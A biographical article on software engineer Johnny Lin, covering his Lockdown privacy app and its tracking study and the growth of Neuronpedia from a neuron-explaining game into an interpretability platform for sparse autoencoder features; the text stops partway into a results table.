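# Johnny Lin: from privacy apps to founding Neuronpedia

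## Work before 2023 at Apple and on the Lockdown privacy app

In 2023, software engineer Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia, a free website for looking inside AI language models. Before that, Lin worked at Apple and, with Rahul Dewan, built Lockdown, an app that stops other apps from sending data to trackers.

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using a neural network made of layers of small units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. For each piece of text, a neuron computes a number called its activation, and a high activation means that the neuron responds strongly to that piece. Nobody assigns neurons their roles, which develop during training. For this reason Neel Nanda, who researches these models, spoke of "growing" them rather than designing them in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Mechanistic interpretability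 is research that tries to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to unrelated things. A single neuron might respond to both French surnames and tax law, so no one description fits it, and studying neurons one at a time by looking at which texts activate them often fails. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that they treat as one unit of meaning (early Neuronpedia posts call a feature a "direction"). To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features at a time. Using only a few makes each feature more likely to have a single meaning, but doesn't guarantee it. Neuronpedia has a page on a feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Two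 newer OpenAI models wrote explanations of this feature, and both described it as references to the company Apple.

### From Apple to Confirmed VPN

Little is public about Lin's time at Apple. When Lockdown came out in July 2019, the news site 9to5Mac called Lin a former engineer on iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Later press reports repeat this description but give no dates or duties. In Lockdown Privacy's *Does it stop third-party tracking?* (2021), the founders call themselves ex-Apple engineers who had spent four years on open-source privacy software. That work therefore began in about 2017, which allows a rough guess at when Lin left Apple.

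That year Lin also published an essay on Medium about scams in Apple's App Store. A badly spelled security app had reached tenth place among the highest-earning productivity apps. Users could start its "free trial" just by touching the phone's fingerprint reader, and the small print set the price at $99.99 for seven days. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated the app's revenue at $80,000 a month. Lin calculated that about 200 subscribers, or 0.4 per cent of the estimated 50,000 people who downloaded the app in April, would produce that sum. Lin suspected that the downloads came from search advertisements, which looked almost like ordinary results and which Apple did not review. However, the advertisement Lin found was for a similar app, not this one.

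Lockdown Privacy reprinted the essay on its blog, *Transparency Matters*, in November 2020. In an author's note, Lin wrote that the essay had received 45,000 "likes" from readers and that writing it had helped spark the interest in trustworthy software that led to Lockdown.

Lin and Dewan's first product was Confirmed VPN, a virtual private network. A VPN encrypts a device's internet traffic and sends it through the provider's server, which hides the traffic from the owner of a café's wi-fi but lets the provider watch it. In a 2020 HostingAdvice interview, *Block Data Tracking Attempts with Lockdown*, Lin gave Facebook's purchase of the VPN company Onavo as the glaring example of this risk. Facebook had bought Onavo in 2013 and used its customers' traffic to monitor competitors. Lin and Dewan then found VPN companies with offshore addresses, unclear owners and no proof of the encryption they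 promised. They started Confirmed VPN in 2017, according to HostingAdvice, and launched it in December 2018, according to 9to5Mac. Dewan, also a former Apple engineer, was at the time chief executive of Duet Display, whose app turns an iPad into a second computer screen.

### How Lockdown blocks trackers

Many apps contain ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies, which sends data to those companies while the app runs. A browser ad blocker can't stop this. Lin told HostingAdvice that the founders looked again at the programming interfaces behind their VPN and realised they could also use them to block such traffic from any app. Lockdown Privacy's website gives a different starting point, in which a data-mining firm offered the founders money, they refused, and they then learned how many other app makers had accepted. The two accounts are compatible, and both come from the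 founders.

MacRumors' *New 'Lockdown' Firewall App Lets You Block Any Connection to Any Domain* describes the basic arrangement. In order, it works like this:

1. The user switches Lockdown on, and it takes up the place that Apple's system provides for a VPN. This puts it between all the apps on the phone and the internet.
2. When an app tries to open a connection, Lockdown compares the destination with its block lists. Some lists come with the app (Facebook, Google and other analytics services), and users can add addresses of their own.
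3. Lockdown refuses a connection to a listed address and enters it in a log that the user can read. Other connections go ahead as usual.

An ordinary VPN would send the traffic through a company's server. Lockdown's firewall has no such server, so its makers don't receive browsing data, but the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, is still visible to every site it reaches. Because the firewall needed no servers, each extra user cost the founders almost nothing, so they gave it away and charged for an optional VPN.

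This kind of blocking is only as good as its lists. In the launch post on Product Hunt, a site where makers present new products, Lin, posting as johnnylin, named the number and accuracy of the lists as the main thing to improve. Two years later, when the company used Lockdown to test other apps, manual checks still found additional trackers.

Ker (2020) wrote in *Lockdown* that a Mac version came out in March 2020 and that the company reported more than 100,000 users. By 2023, the company reported over a million.

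### Open code and audits

In the launch post, Lin argued for publishing Lockdown's code because a firewall can see every connection a phone makes, so a malicious one would be excellent spyware. He again cited Onavo as a warning, and the founders put the code on the software-sharing site GitHub on the day of release. Publishing the code does much to address this concern for the firewall, which runs on the phone. It does less for the VPN, because outsiders can't tell from published code what is actually running on a company's servers or what its employees do there.

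The founders responded by creating their own standard, Openly Operated. To be certified, a company must publish the code of its app and servers, the servers' set-up and a record of what employees do on them. It must also attach evidence to each privacy claim, and outside auditors check each piece. Lockdown's April 2021 audit had 582 references and 1,164 verifications, two for each reference. For example, a reader who clicked on the claim that modern encryption protects user data saw two passages of source code and an encyclopedia entry on the encryption method, each with the usernames of two auditors who had approved it.

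This offers more than a privacy policy does, and anyone with the skill could repeat the checks. But the founders wrote the standard, built the auditing tool and certified their own products first, so the certificate is weaker evidence than one from an established body. An audit also describes the software and its operators only at the time of the audit, which mattered when the app changed owners.

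### Essays on privacy and the tracking study

Lin kept writing while running the company. For one essay, which Ker quotes from Medium, he tested the "Do Not Sell My Personal Data" buttons that websites added to comply with a California law. Several shops asked for more personal details before they would process the request. The news site The Hill sent readers to the privacy policies of 32 advertising and tracking companies. On other sites, readers had to repeat the process on every device and browser, and again after clearing cookies. Lin concluded that blocking the trackers was better, which was also an argument for using Lockdown.

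A second essay, from December 2020, criticized the privacy labels that Apple had just introduced in the App Store. Developers fill in these labels themselves, and Apple does not verify them. Lin argued that this rewards dishonesty. Suppose two email apps both collect basic analytics, and one also sells its users' emails. If that app declares nothing while the other declares its analytics, a careful customer will pick the app that sells emails. Fast Company republished the piece. Lockdown's blog prints it without a personal byline, but Lin's name appears above the extract in the weblog post *Apple's "Privacy Nutrition Labels" Are a Blessing and a Curse*. The essay also refers to the 2017 piece on scams as its author's earlier work, which links that piece to Lin too.

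The company's most substantial research followed in September 2021. *Study by Lockdown Privacy Finds Big-Name Apps Like DoorDash, Peacock TV*, another blog post, credits it to Lin and Sean Halloran. The study examined App Tracking Transparency, which Apple had introduced that April. Before tracking a user, an app must show a dialog with two choices, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the user declines, Apple withholds the identifier that advertisers use to recognise the device, and its rules forbid recognising the device by other means.

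Lin and Halloran ran ten highly ranked apps twice each on an iPhone XR, once with each choice. In each run, they signed up afresh and used the app normally for at most two minutes while Lockdown logged every attempt to contact a tracker.

| App | Attempts after "Ask App Not to Track" | Attempts after "Allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 39 | 42 |
| Grubhub | 222 | 302 |
| Run Rich 3D | 53 | 53 |
| Streamer Life! | 169 | 144 |
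| Subway Surfers | 42 | 41 |
| DoorDash | 170 | 168 |
| Peacock TV | 15 | 57 |
| Starbucks (showed no dialog) | 21 | 21 |
| Cash App (showed no dialog) | 25 | 25 |
| Telegram (no trackers found) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 756 | 853 |

The apps contacted 50 trackers whether or not the testers allowed tracking. Tracking attempts fell by 97, from 853 with tracking allowed to 756 with it denied. Lockdown Privacy reports a drop of about 13 per cent because it divided by the smaller total; the drop from 853 is 11 per cent. Only seven apps can be properly compared, and attempts by two of them, Grubhub and Peacock TV, fell by more than 97 combined. Each setting was tested in one short run, so differences of this size in a single app could be chance. The list of trackers is firmer evidence, since it was the same for both settings in all seven apps.

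Whether this makes Apple's system "functionally useless", in the study's words, depends on the definition of tracking. Apple defines it as linking data from one company's app with data from another's to target or measure advertising, with exceptions for purposes such as fraud detection. Lin and Halloran counted any unnecessary transfer of data to a third party, and their list of trackers includes Bugsnag, a crash-reporting service. Connecting to such a service doesn't break Apple's rules. Lin and Halloran replied that Apple's definition is so narrow, and relies so heavily on trackers' own claims, that nobody could enforce it.

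Two other findings relate more directly to Apple's rules. The testers found that after a user had declined tracking, Grubhub still gave the marketing company Braze the user's name and exact location. Run Rich 3D gave the advertising network Chartboost the device's name, the time of its last restart to the second, and its battery level and screen brightness to 15 decimal places. Such details can together single out one phone without Apple's identifier, which is known as fingerprinting. The testers also registered a dummy app with two tracking services and found that they could set it to follow users for advertising after they had refused, with a few clicks at Kochava and one button at AppsFlyer. This shows that the services made it easy to break the rules, but not which of the ten apps had done so.

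The Washington Post investigated with Lockdown and published its findings the same month. According to 9to5Mac's *Popular iPhone apps are using sneaky techniques to identify you*, the newspaper reported that Subway Surfers sent Chartboost 29 data points after the user had asked not to be tracked. Game World Observer names Streamer Life! and Run Rich 3D as the other two games that did this. The Post had told Apple about the apps several weeks earlier but had seen no action. Sybo, the maker of Subway Surfers, said that the game needed to send some data to advertising networks to function and that it did not track users for advertising without consent.

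### The sale of Lockdown

In February 2023 Lockdown Privacy's *Lockdown 2.0* (2023) announced that Appex Group, a mobile software company in Boston, had acquired the app. Lin and Dewan stayed on as strategic advisers. The announcement said that Appex was paying for new features and a faster blocking engine, which the "two-person team" had lacked the resources to build. It also said that the code would stay open and that a fifth audit was nearly complete. Lockdown's website instead describes the handover as a 2022 partnership with Newry Global Media, and does not make clear how Newry is related to Appex.

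By May 2026, Celestian Golden Apps SL had replaced Appex as the seller on *Lockdown Privacy*'s App Store listing. It charged $4.99 a month for the advanced firewall and $12.99 for the VPN, while basic blocking remained free. The listing gave a figure of over 300,000 users, again the seller's own, and still advertised open code and a 38-page audit report. The latest post on Lockdown's blog is the Appex announcement, and the blog doesn't explain how Celestian came to sell the app.

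Skates (2025), in *Lockdown app is no longer trustworthy?*, asked on a privacy forum whether the app was still safe under its new owner, and said that it no longer blocked advertisements as well as before. People who replied in the five-post thread recommended other products, but nobody produced evidence of wrongdoing. Lin had encouraged this kind of question in his 2020 essay on privacy labels, which advised readers to check who owns a privacy app and whether it is a real company.

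### The link to Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin is a common name, and Neuronpedia's descriptions of its founder don't name Lockdown. *Neuronpedia* (Lin, 2023) describes Lin as an ex-Apple engineer who had founded "a privacy startup". Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* adds that Lin had written about the startup in Fast Company and the Washington Post. The most detailed match with the Johnny Lin behind Lockdown is in a funding request, Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, where Lin claims an earlier app with more than 1,000,000 "organic" downloads (those gained without paid advertising) and writing featured in the Post, Forbes and Fast Company.

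Each of these details fits Lockdown. Its makers claimed to have reached a million users organically, Fast Company republished Lin's essay, Forbes covered the app in 2020 and the Post drew on the tracking study. The dates also fit, since Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023, which was a few months after the sale was announced. The identification is an inference, but so many specific matches make it very unlikely that these are two different Johnny Lins.

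## The first Neuronpedia in 2023, a game about neurons

After leaving the company behind Lockdown, Lin asked 80,000 Hours for career advice. The organisation introduced Lin to William Saunders, an OpenAI researcher, who gave informal advice on what software might help AI safety research. Lin stressed that Saunders was not speaking for any company.

Saunders knew this problem firsthand. In May 2023, OpenAI had published a method for explaining one language model's neurons with another and scoring how good each explanation was. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Saunders with the first version of the scoring method, which Lin then built into Neuronpedia.

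Lin announced the site on 26 July 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, and said that work on it had begun three weeks earlier. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the code repository as created on 21 June, about five weeks before the announcement. Perhaps Lin opened the repository before starting on the prototypes, or "three weeks" was a loose figure. The story of the career advice also comes only from Lin.

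The first prototype was a reference site where visitors could browse random neurons. It combined OpenAI's data with Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's collection of the texts that most activate each neuron in various models. Lin then turned the site into a game.

### Playing the game

Lin wanted Neuronpedia to be a Wikipedia for neurons that people could write without technical knowledge. In each round, the player saw one neuron from GPT-2 Small (the "puzzle") and the texts that activated it most (the "clues"). The player then voted for an existing explanation of the neuron or wrote a new one. The first puzzles all came from layer 6. In an advanced mode, players could also type their own text and see how strongly it activated the neuron.

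Lin hoped that millions of people would eventually play every day, as they do crosswords, and that some would go on to work in AI safety. He also hoped that AI companies would post new versions of their models as sets of puzzles and use the answers to make the models safer.

Testers on LessWrong praised the design, and one called the game addictive, but they also found many problems. The site made people log in partway through and then discarded their first answer, and the server ran out of memory and crashed. Some of the texts were erotic, because half of them came from a scrape of the web. Lin tried to filter out neurons with such texts but found that nearly every neuron had some text that looked explicit, so he filtered individual texts instead.

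Several testers worried that seeing other people's explanations first would bias their own. Lin agreed this was a risk but wanted to avoid near-duplicates, which can split the vote. If some players choose "banana" and others "bananas", a worse answer such as "cherry" can win.

By the time Lin declared version 1.0 ready, later in 2023, Neuronpedia had become a role-playing game with pixel art, levels, equipment and potions. Players wrote explanations in "Explain Mode" and checked other people's in "Dig Mode", where they earned bones to spend on things like hats for their character's pet. Lin found it hard to make the game both fun and useful. Winning at Wordle feels fair because the puzzle has a definite solution, but a neuron may have no correct explanation.

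### How the explanation score worked

Each piece of text for which a neuron computes an activation is a token, meaning a word or part of a word. OpenAI's method uses the activations to test an explanation:

1. One model, the explainer, receives some texts along with the neuron's activation on each token. It writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, a step that Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI used GPT-4 for this, and on Neuronpedia players could write explanations too.
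2. Another model, the simulator, receives the explanation and a text but not the real activations. It guesses what the activation on each token would be if the explanation were right.
3. A program compares the guesses with the real activations. The score is the correlation between the two, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 when the guesses are no help.

If *a* stands for the real activations, *s* for the simulated ones, and a bar for an average over all tokens, the correlation is:

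r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

The reasoning is that a good explanation should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict its behaviour. But Lin found the score could favour the worse of two explanations. Suppose a neuron activates most strongly on the word "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. Lin thought this was because the scoring often ignored a token's context.

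The table shows one way this could happen. All its numbers are invented.

| | a | black | cat | slept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "the word 'cat'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Simulated from "cat with a color before it" | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.87 |

Because the longer explanation contains the word "color", the simulator wrongly predicts some activation on "black", which lowers that explanation's score by 0.13. The shorter explanation's score doesn't drop, because the only cat in the text happens to be black.

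The real neuron stays at 0 throughout a second text, "her cat slept". The shorter explanation leads the simulator to predict 10 for "cat", while the longer one leads it to predict 0. Over all seven tokens of the two texts, the shorter explanation now scores 0.65 and the longer, better one scores 0.88.

The choice of test texts therefore matters a lot. Lin wrote on Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund charitable projects, that Neuronpedia scored explanations on the texts with the highest known activations. A plain "cat" that didn't activate the neuron would rarely be among them. The site also didn't rescore old explanations when someone found a text that activated the neuron more strongly.

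Lin was considering several remedies when version 1.0 came out: training a model specially for scoring, using players' verdicts from Dig Mode, and replacing the AI scorer with simple text-matching rules, as a player had suggested. None was finished.

A larger problem was that even if scores ranked explanations correctly, a high-scoring one might only describe a correlation and fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, as Leike, Wu and colleagues warned in OpenAI's announcement of the method. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model in Lin's game. They checked whether each neuron activated on every text that referred to the concept in its explanation, and on no others. They also intervened on neurons to see whether the model used them to represent that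 concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

### What the players produced

Scoring each new explanation cost Lin about $0.24, so players could submit only three a day at first. After complaints, he raised the limit to ten within hours of the launch, which meant a player could cost him about $2.40 a day. Some testers offered to continue without scores, and Lin considered letting them queue drafts.

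By the end of the beta, according to Lin, players had written more than 3,000 explanations, and over half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Players had also cast over 500 votes and verified over 2,000 explanations. At $0.24 each, scoring 3,000 explanations would have cost about $720.

Beating GPT-4 was easier than it may sound. OpenAI's summary of its research, reposted as AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans. Neuronpedia's players could also read the existing explanations before writing their own and skip any neuron that made no sense to them. The result shows that people could often improve on GPT-4's text by the measure Lin used, but it isn't a fair estimate of how well people and GPT-4 explain neurons in general.

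One tester suggested that the improvement came from people noticing the exact keywords or phrases that many of the neurons seemed to respond to, which let them write much more precise explanations. GPT-4 tended to propose vague topics or sentiments instead.

Lin's later totals differ. In a funding update on Manifund from around the start of 2024, Lin reported about 20,000 explanations and about 10,000 verifications. In the 2025 retrospective, he reported over 10,000 explanations submitted by users, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Both totals could be correct, since the later one is only a minimum and the earlier one may include explanations that users didn't write. Lin hasn't explained the difference, and nobody else has published a count.

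### Objections to explaining single neurons

Lin's announcement listed ways Neuronpedia could fail. The public might not care about AI safety, or might find the game dull. Even the best human explanations might be poor, and the scoring might be too bad to fix. Lin also listed bugs, spam, lack of money, legal threats from AI companies, and being too slow to stop a dangerous AI. The most discussed item was that neurons might be the wrong unit to study.

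Nanda made this case in the comments, pointing to polysemantic neurons. Nanda called the problem "pretty insurmountable" but didn't think it doomed the website, and proposed a button for marking a neuron as a polysemantic mess. Lin promised to address the problem before promoting the game more widely and listed options including Nanda's button, votes for several explanations at once, and explanations joined by "or", such as "cat or tomato or purple".

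These changes would have allowed more accurate descriptions of polysemantic neurons without making the neurons easier to understand. An "or" explanation can score well without explaining why one neuron responds to both cats and tomatoes. Lin also saw that if a neuron had four or five meanings, players could submit the same list in different orders and split the vote.

Another commenter argued that the texts that activate a neuron only partly explain what it does. Each layer of the model reads from a shared set of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own results to it. Two neurons can respond to similar texts but write different things to the stream, and so have quite different functions. The commenter gave the first neuron the game had shown them as an example. Its automatic explanation, about expressing personal feelings, plainly didn't fit, but the commenter couldn't come up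 with a better one.

On Manifund, Anton Makiievskyi questioned how naming neurons would help AI safety, despite having enjoyed the game enough to ask for a subscription. Makiievskyi also asked why the network couldn't write the explanations itself. Lin answered that GPT-4 already wrote them, but not very well, so the site asked people to help.

Lin hoped that safety lessons from a small model would carry over to larger ones. If researchers found a neuron, or a group of neurons, for violent actions, they might be able to reduce its influence. Lin conceded that this could damage something else in the model and added that they were "by no means an expert". A good explanation score would not be enough for this. Researchers would also have to show that changing the neuron changes the behaviour, and Huang and colleagues found GPT-4's explanations weakest on this point.

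According to the 2025 retrospective, Lin also thought the players' explanations and their scores could be used to train a model to explain neurons accurately. This is a better answer to Makiievskyi's question about automation, because people would be teaching the machine to do the job, but Lin reported no such model from the game.

### The first sparse autoencoder features

In the same comment thread, Hoagy Cunningham wrote that the best guess for the right unit was a direction, or feature, and offered to break down layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder. Cunningham said such features were easier to interpret than neurons but did not capture everything in the model's activations. Logan Riggs, who was working on the same method, had already found one direction for German text and another for words in title case. Lin called moving beyond single neurons a high priority and opened a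 channel for it on the project's chat server.

Cunningham, Riggs, Aidan Ewart and others published their research that September as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They thanked Saunders and the rest of OpenAI's team for advice on the experiments, and OpenAI for the credits that paid for automatic explanations.

By version 1.0, Neuronpedia also included features supplied by Cunningham, Riggs and Ewart, and players could explain these features in the same way as neurons. Lin found the features less polysemantic than neurons, but only about 3,000 ever activated, and about 800 of those did so rather weakly. He attributed the small number to limited computing power and researcher time, and expected more computing power to produce better features.

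People disagreed about the value of this early research. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work, had been paying Riggs $40,000 every six months and had also supported Cunningham. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) rank sparse autoencoder research, by both independent researchers and the AI company Anthropic, among the year's most meaningful advances in the field in the fund's report, *May 2023 to March 2024*. They add that an unnamed senior researcher strongly disagreed and thought Anthropic's work much more valuable because it gave others enough evidence to build on.

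### The first funding

At launch, Neuronpedia had no income or backers. Lin worked on it full time and personally paid for hosting, servers and the use of OpenAI's models.

The first outside money came through Manifund, which gives selected people a budget to award as they see fit. Austin Chen used such a budget to give Lin $2,500 for work already done. Chen admired the site's polish, liked that Lin had built a working demo before asking for money, and pointed to Lin's record of releasing useful apps. Chen estimated that the three or four weeks of engineering would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates.

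Chen was much less sure about the idea itself. They couldn't tell whether the game was fun enough to spread on its own, and had even less sense of whether it would help technical AI safety. The grant was therefore mostly a bet on Lin as a builder. Chen later called it one of their most prescient grants, though by then Neuronpedia was no longer a game.

A larger grant followed, but its exact source is unclear. On Manifund, Joel Becker congratulated Lin on a grant "from EV", and Lin replied that the funding request there would fall by $25,000. Elsewhere, Lin described a three-month grant from "an EA fund", one linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. "EV" is probably Effective Ventures, which was then the legal host of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds.

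So one of these funds probably paid, but neither Lin nor Becker said which. Zhang and colleagues don't mention Lin among the grants they describe. The Long-Term Future Fund could still have paid, because they describe only a selection of grants, and 38 of the fund's grantees had asked to stay anonymous or be left out of the public reports.

As the three months came to an end, Lin asked for new donors and said investors were welcome too, but doubted that an AI safety game would earn them more than the stock market. By 9 February 2024 the grants had run out, and Lin was again paying for Neuronpedia alone.

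## From game to open-source research platform, 2024 to March 2025

Lin began building Neuronpedia for researchers as well as players before the grants ran out. In a post around the start of 2024, they used it to explore features OpenAI had found in GPT-2 Small. They asked interpretability researchers in a Manifund update what would make the site more useful, and soon afterwards they dropped the game.

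Lin later explained that the game, though interesting, served only "one facet of a specific research question", and they wanted to help more researchers with more kinds of work. SAEs had also greatly increased the number of features to explain. The independent researcher Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs, one for each layer of GPT2-Small, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published on 2 February 2024. According to Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page, each has 24,576 features, for a total of 294,912. That was more than ten times the number of explanations the game had collected, and scoring one explanation for each feature at the game's price per score would have cost about $71,000.

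### Working with Joseph Bloom

Lin put about the first 3,000 features from each layer on Neuronpedia without asking, then told Bloom in a comment under the post. "I hope you don't mind," Lin wrote, adding that the features were so good that interesting ones were easy to find. The rest followed within weeks. Lin later did the same with another team's transcoders, which are networks that imitate what one part of a model computes, and made about 22,000 dashboards for one layer.

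Bloom had worked as a data scientist at a software company for biomedical researchers. The new plan for Neuronpedia drew on that field, where laboratories share large databases of genes, proteins and diseases. Lin and Bloom wanted a similar database for the insides of neural networks, so that researchers without an engineering team could study features that others had found.

Lin wrote all the code and did the design, operations, bug fixing and fundraising. Bloom tried out the site, advised on what to build next, introduced Lin to other researchers, and trained new SAEs. Lin described this division of work in a funding request, and in a retrospective also credited the change of purpose to Bloom's direction.

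### What a feature dashboard contains

One of the features Lin showed Bloom responds to Star Wars. Its label, 5-RES-JB:1681, means feature 1681 in layer 5 of the "residuals by Joseph Bloom". Its dashboard, like the others, follows a layout that Anthropic had designed and that Callum McDougall had reproduced as free software. The main parts are:

- Top activations: the texts on which the feature responds most strongly. A researcher reads them to see what they have in common, which here might be the films themselves or science fiction in general.
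- Activation density: how often the feature activates across a large sample of text, and how strongly. A Star Wars feature should be rare. If it activated on a tenth of all tokens, the top texts would be a poor guide to what it usually does.
- Top logits: a logit is the score a model gives to each possible next token, and this list has the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. It covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, not what later layers do with it.
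- Explanation and score: a short description by a person or an AI model, scored with the method from the game. Lin's own explanation of the Star Wars feature scored 96 out of 100.

The list of logits partly addresses the 2023 objection that a neuron's top texts don't reveal its function, because readers can see on the dashboards when two features with similar top texts promote different tokens.

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, because they leave out texts that activate it weakly or not at all. Neuronpedia therefore runs the models on its own servers and lets visitors test a feature on new text. Someone who doubts the Star Wars label could type a sentence about Star Trek. A strong activation would suggest that the label is too narrow.

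### Search, steering and the programming interface

Neuronpedia offers two kinds of search to help visitors find the right dashboard. One compares the visitor's words with the written explanations and returns those closest in meaning, so its results are limited by the quality of the explanations. The other runs a text through the model and lists the features that respond most. It works without explanations, which matters when most features have poor ones or none. Lin demonstrated it with "the cat sat on the mat at MATS", a pun on the name of a research training programme.

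Steering lets a visitor change a feature and watch what the model writes. At a chosen layer, the model's activations form a list of numbers, *h*, and the feature is a direction, *d*, in the same space. The simplest method adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. In Neuronpedia's example, if strengthening a cat feature makes the model write about cats, the feature affects the output and doesn't merely respond to texts about cats. A large α can also make the model stop following its instructions, so a researcher has to check what else has changed.

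In March 2024, Neuronpedia opened an API, a programming interface that lets other people's software use the site directly. A researcher could add a few characters to a dashboard's address to get its contents in a form that a program can read. Lin asked people not to do this 100,000 times in a loop and offered them a copy of the data instead. Lin calls the API the world's first for interpretability and steering, though steering was still only a plan in the funding request of February 2024.

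Two years later, *ConceptTracer* (2026), which introduces a tool for studying neurons, described Neuronpedia as the only application its authors knew of for interactively exploring a network's internal representations. The paper also noted as a limitation that Neuronpedia centred on SAE features, which take a lot of computing power to find, rather than on the model's own neurons or on concepts chosen in advance.

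### Paying for the new platform

With the money gone on 9 February 2024, Lin asked donors on Manifund for $250,000 to run the site for a year. The request gives the period as February 2023 to February 2024, almost certainly a slip for the following year. It breaks down like this:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal, state and local taxes | $90,000 a year |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month |
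| Contractors, perhaps an intern | $3,000 a month |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month |

These items add up to between $222,000 and $270,000, more than a third of it for tax. Lin called the sum close to the minimum and said $500,000 would be ideal, because they were working more than 70 hours a week and doing every job themselves. Larger models would also cost more, since GPT-2 XL needed expensive graphics chips, while GPT-2 Small could more or less run on ordinary processors.

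Lin had applied a few days earlier to the Long-Term Future Fund and to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. The Long-Term Future Fund agreed to pay for a year, which allowed Lin to keep working full time. Manifund's 2026 review of early grants lists three later donors: Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In March 2025, Lin acknowledged the last two and OpenAI's Superalignment team. Neither list gives amounts.

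### Decode Research and Gemma Scope

Decode Research brought Lin's website and Bloom's software under one organisation. Bloom had used a separate $25,000 grant through Manifund for independent research, and had released SAELens, a free library for working with SAEs. Bloom claims the title of co-founder and says Decode Research provides infrastructure for AI safety research. Its exact founding date is unclear, but it was seeking money for a large project with Google DeepMind around the time the project was released in August 2024. Ashgro, a non-profit, is its fiscal sponsor and receives donations on its behalf. Bloom later left to lead a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

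The DeepMind project, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), released SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of a third, larger one, because training so many SAEs costs more than most researchers outside industry can afford. Neuronpedia hosted the interactive demonstration.

Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges then asked for money for computing on behalf of Decode Research. They planned to make 40 million dashboards with automatic explanations, over a hundred times as many as for Bloom's GPT-2 features, and had made about a fifth of them. People could check only a tiny share of that many explanations, which became important when other researchers started using them as data.

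### Tools for other people's research

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, relied on Lin's software in a study of how to train SAEs. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual goal of reproducing activations can waste features on patterns in the text that the model barely uses. They trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead. Ordinary SAEs needed more than twice as many active features per token to preserve the model's performance equally well.

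To check that the new features were still understandable, Braun and colleagues used Lin's adaptation of OpenAI's explanation software on about 200 features per SAE. One version of the new SAEs scored at least as well as the ordinary ones. The scoring used only texts that activated a feature strongly, so, like the game, it didn't test explanations against weaker activations. The team called the score imperfect but useful for comparing SAEs. They thanked Lin for the tool, and Lin and Bloom for hosting the features.

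Lin had a larger part in SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) credits Lin as one of five authors who contributed equally. According to its contributions statement, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project, while Lin helped build the infrastructure and run the tests, and made the website for browsing the results.

Researchers had usually judged an SAE by how accurately it reproduced activations with a given number of active features. SAEBench, which has eight measures, also tests how well SAEs do what people want them for. One test checks whether researchers can use an SAE to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. Another looks for gaps in features, such as a "starts with S" feature that misses 5 per cent of words starting with S because other features activate instead.

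The team tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably bring better scores on the practical ones. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse at reproducing activations but did best on five of the eight measures at typical settings.

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench who by then worked at Decode Research, later examined six of the suite's tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He found that two tests the SAEBench team had invented could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained, and he advised against using either. Both were among the five on which Matryoshka had done best, so that part of the result is now less convincing.

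### AxBench and the doubts about sparse autoencoders

When Lin and Bloom announced the new Neuronpedia in March 2024, they called themselves "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs. They hoped that if the method turned out to be bad, their work would help people find out quickly, for instance by comparing SAEs with other techniques.

Less than a year later, a Stanford-led team made such a comparison in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The team took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's list of explanations for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. It then tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text and steer the model to include it in an answer.

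For steering, an AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and reading fluently (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a zero on any count makes the whole score zero. An answer that constantly mentions cats but ignores the question therefore scores zero. The detection score was the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

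| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
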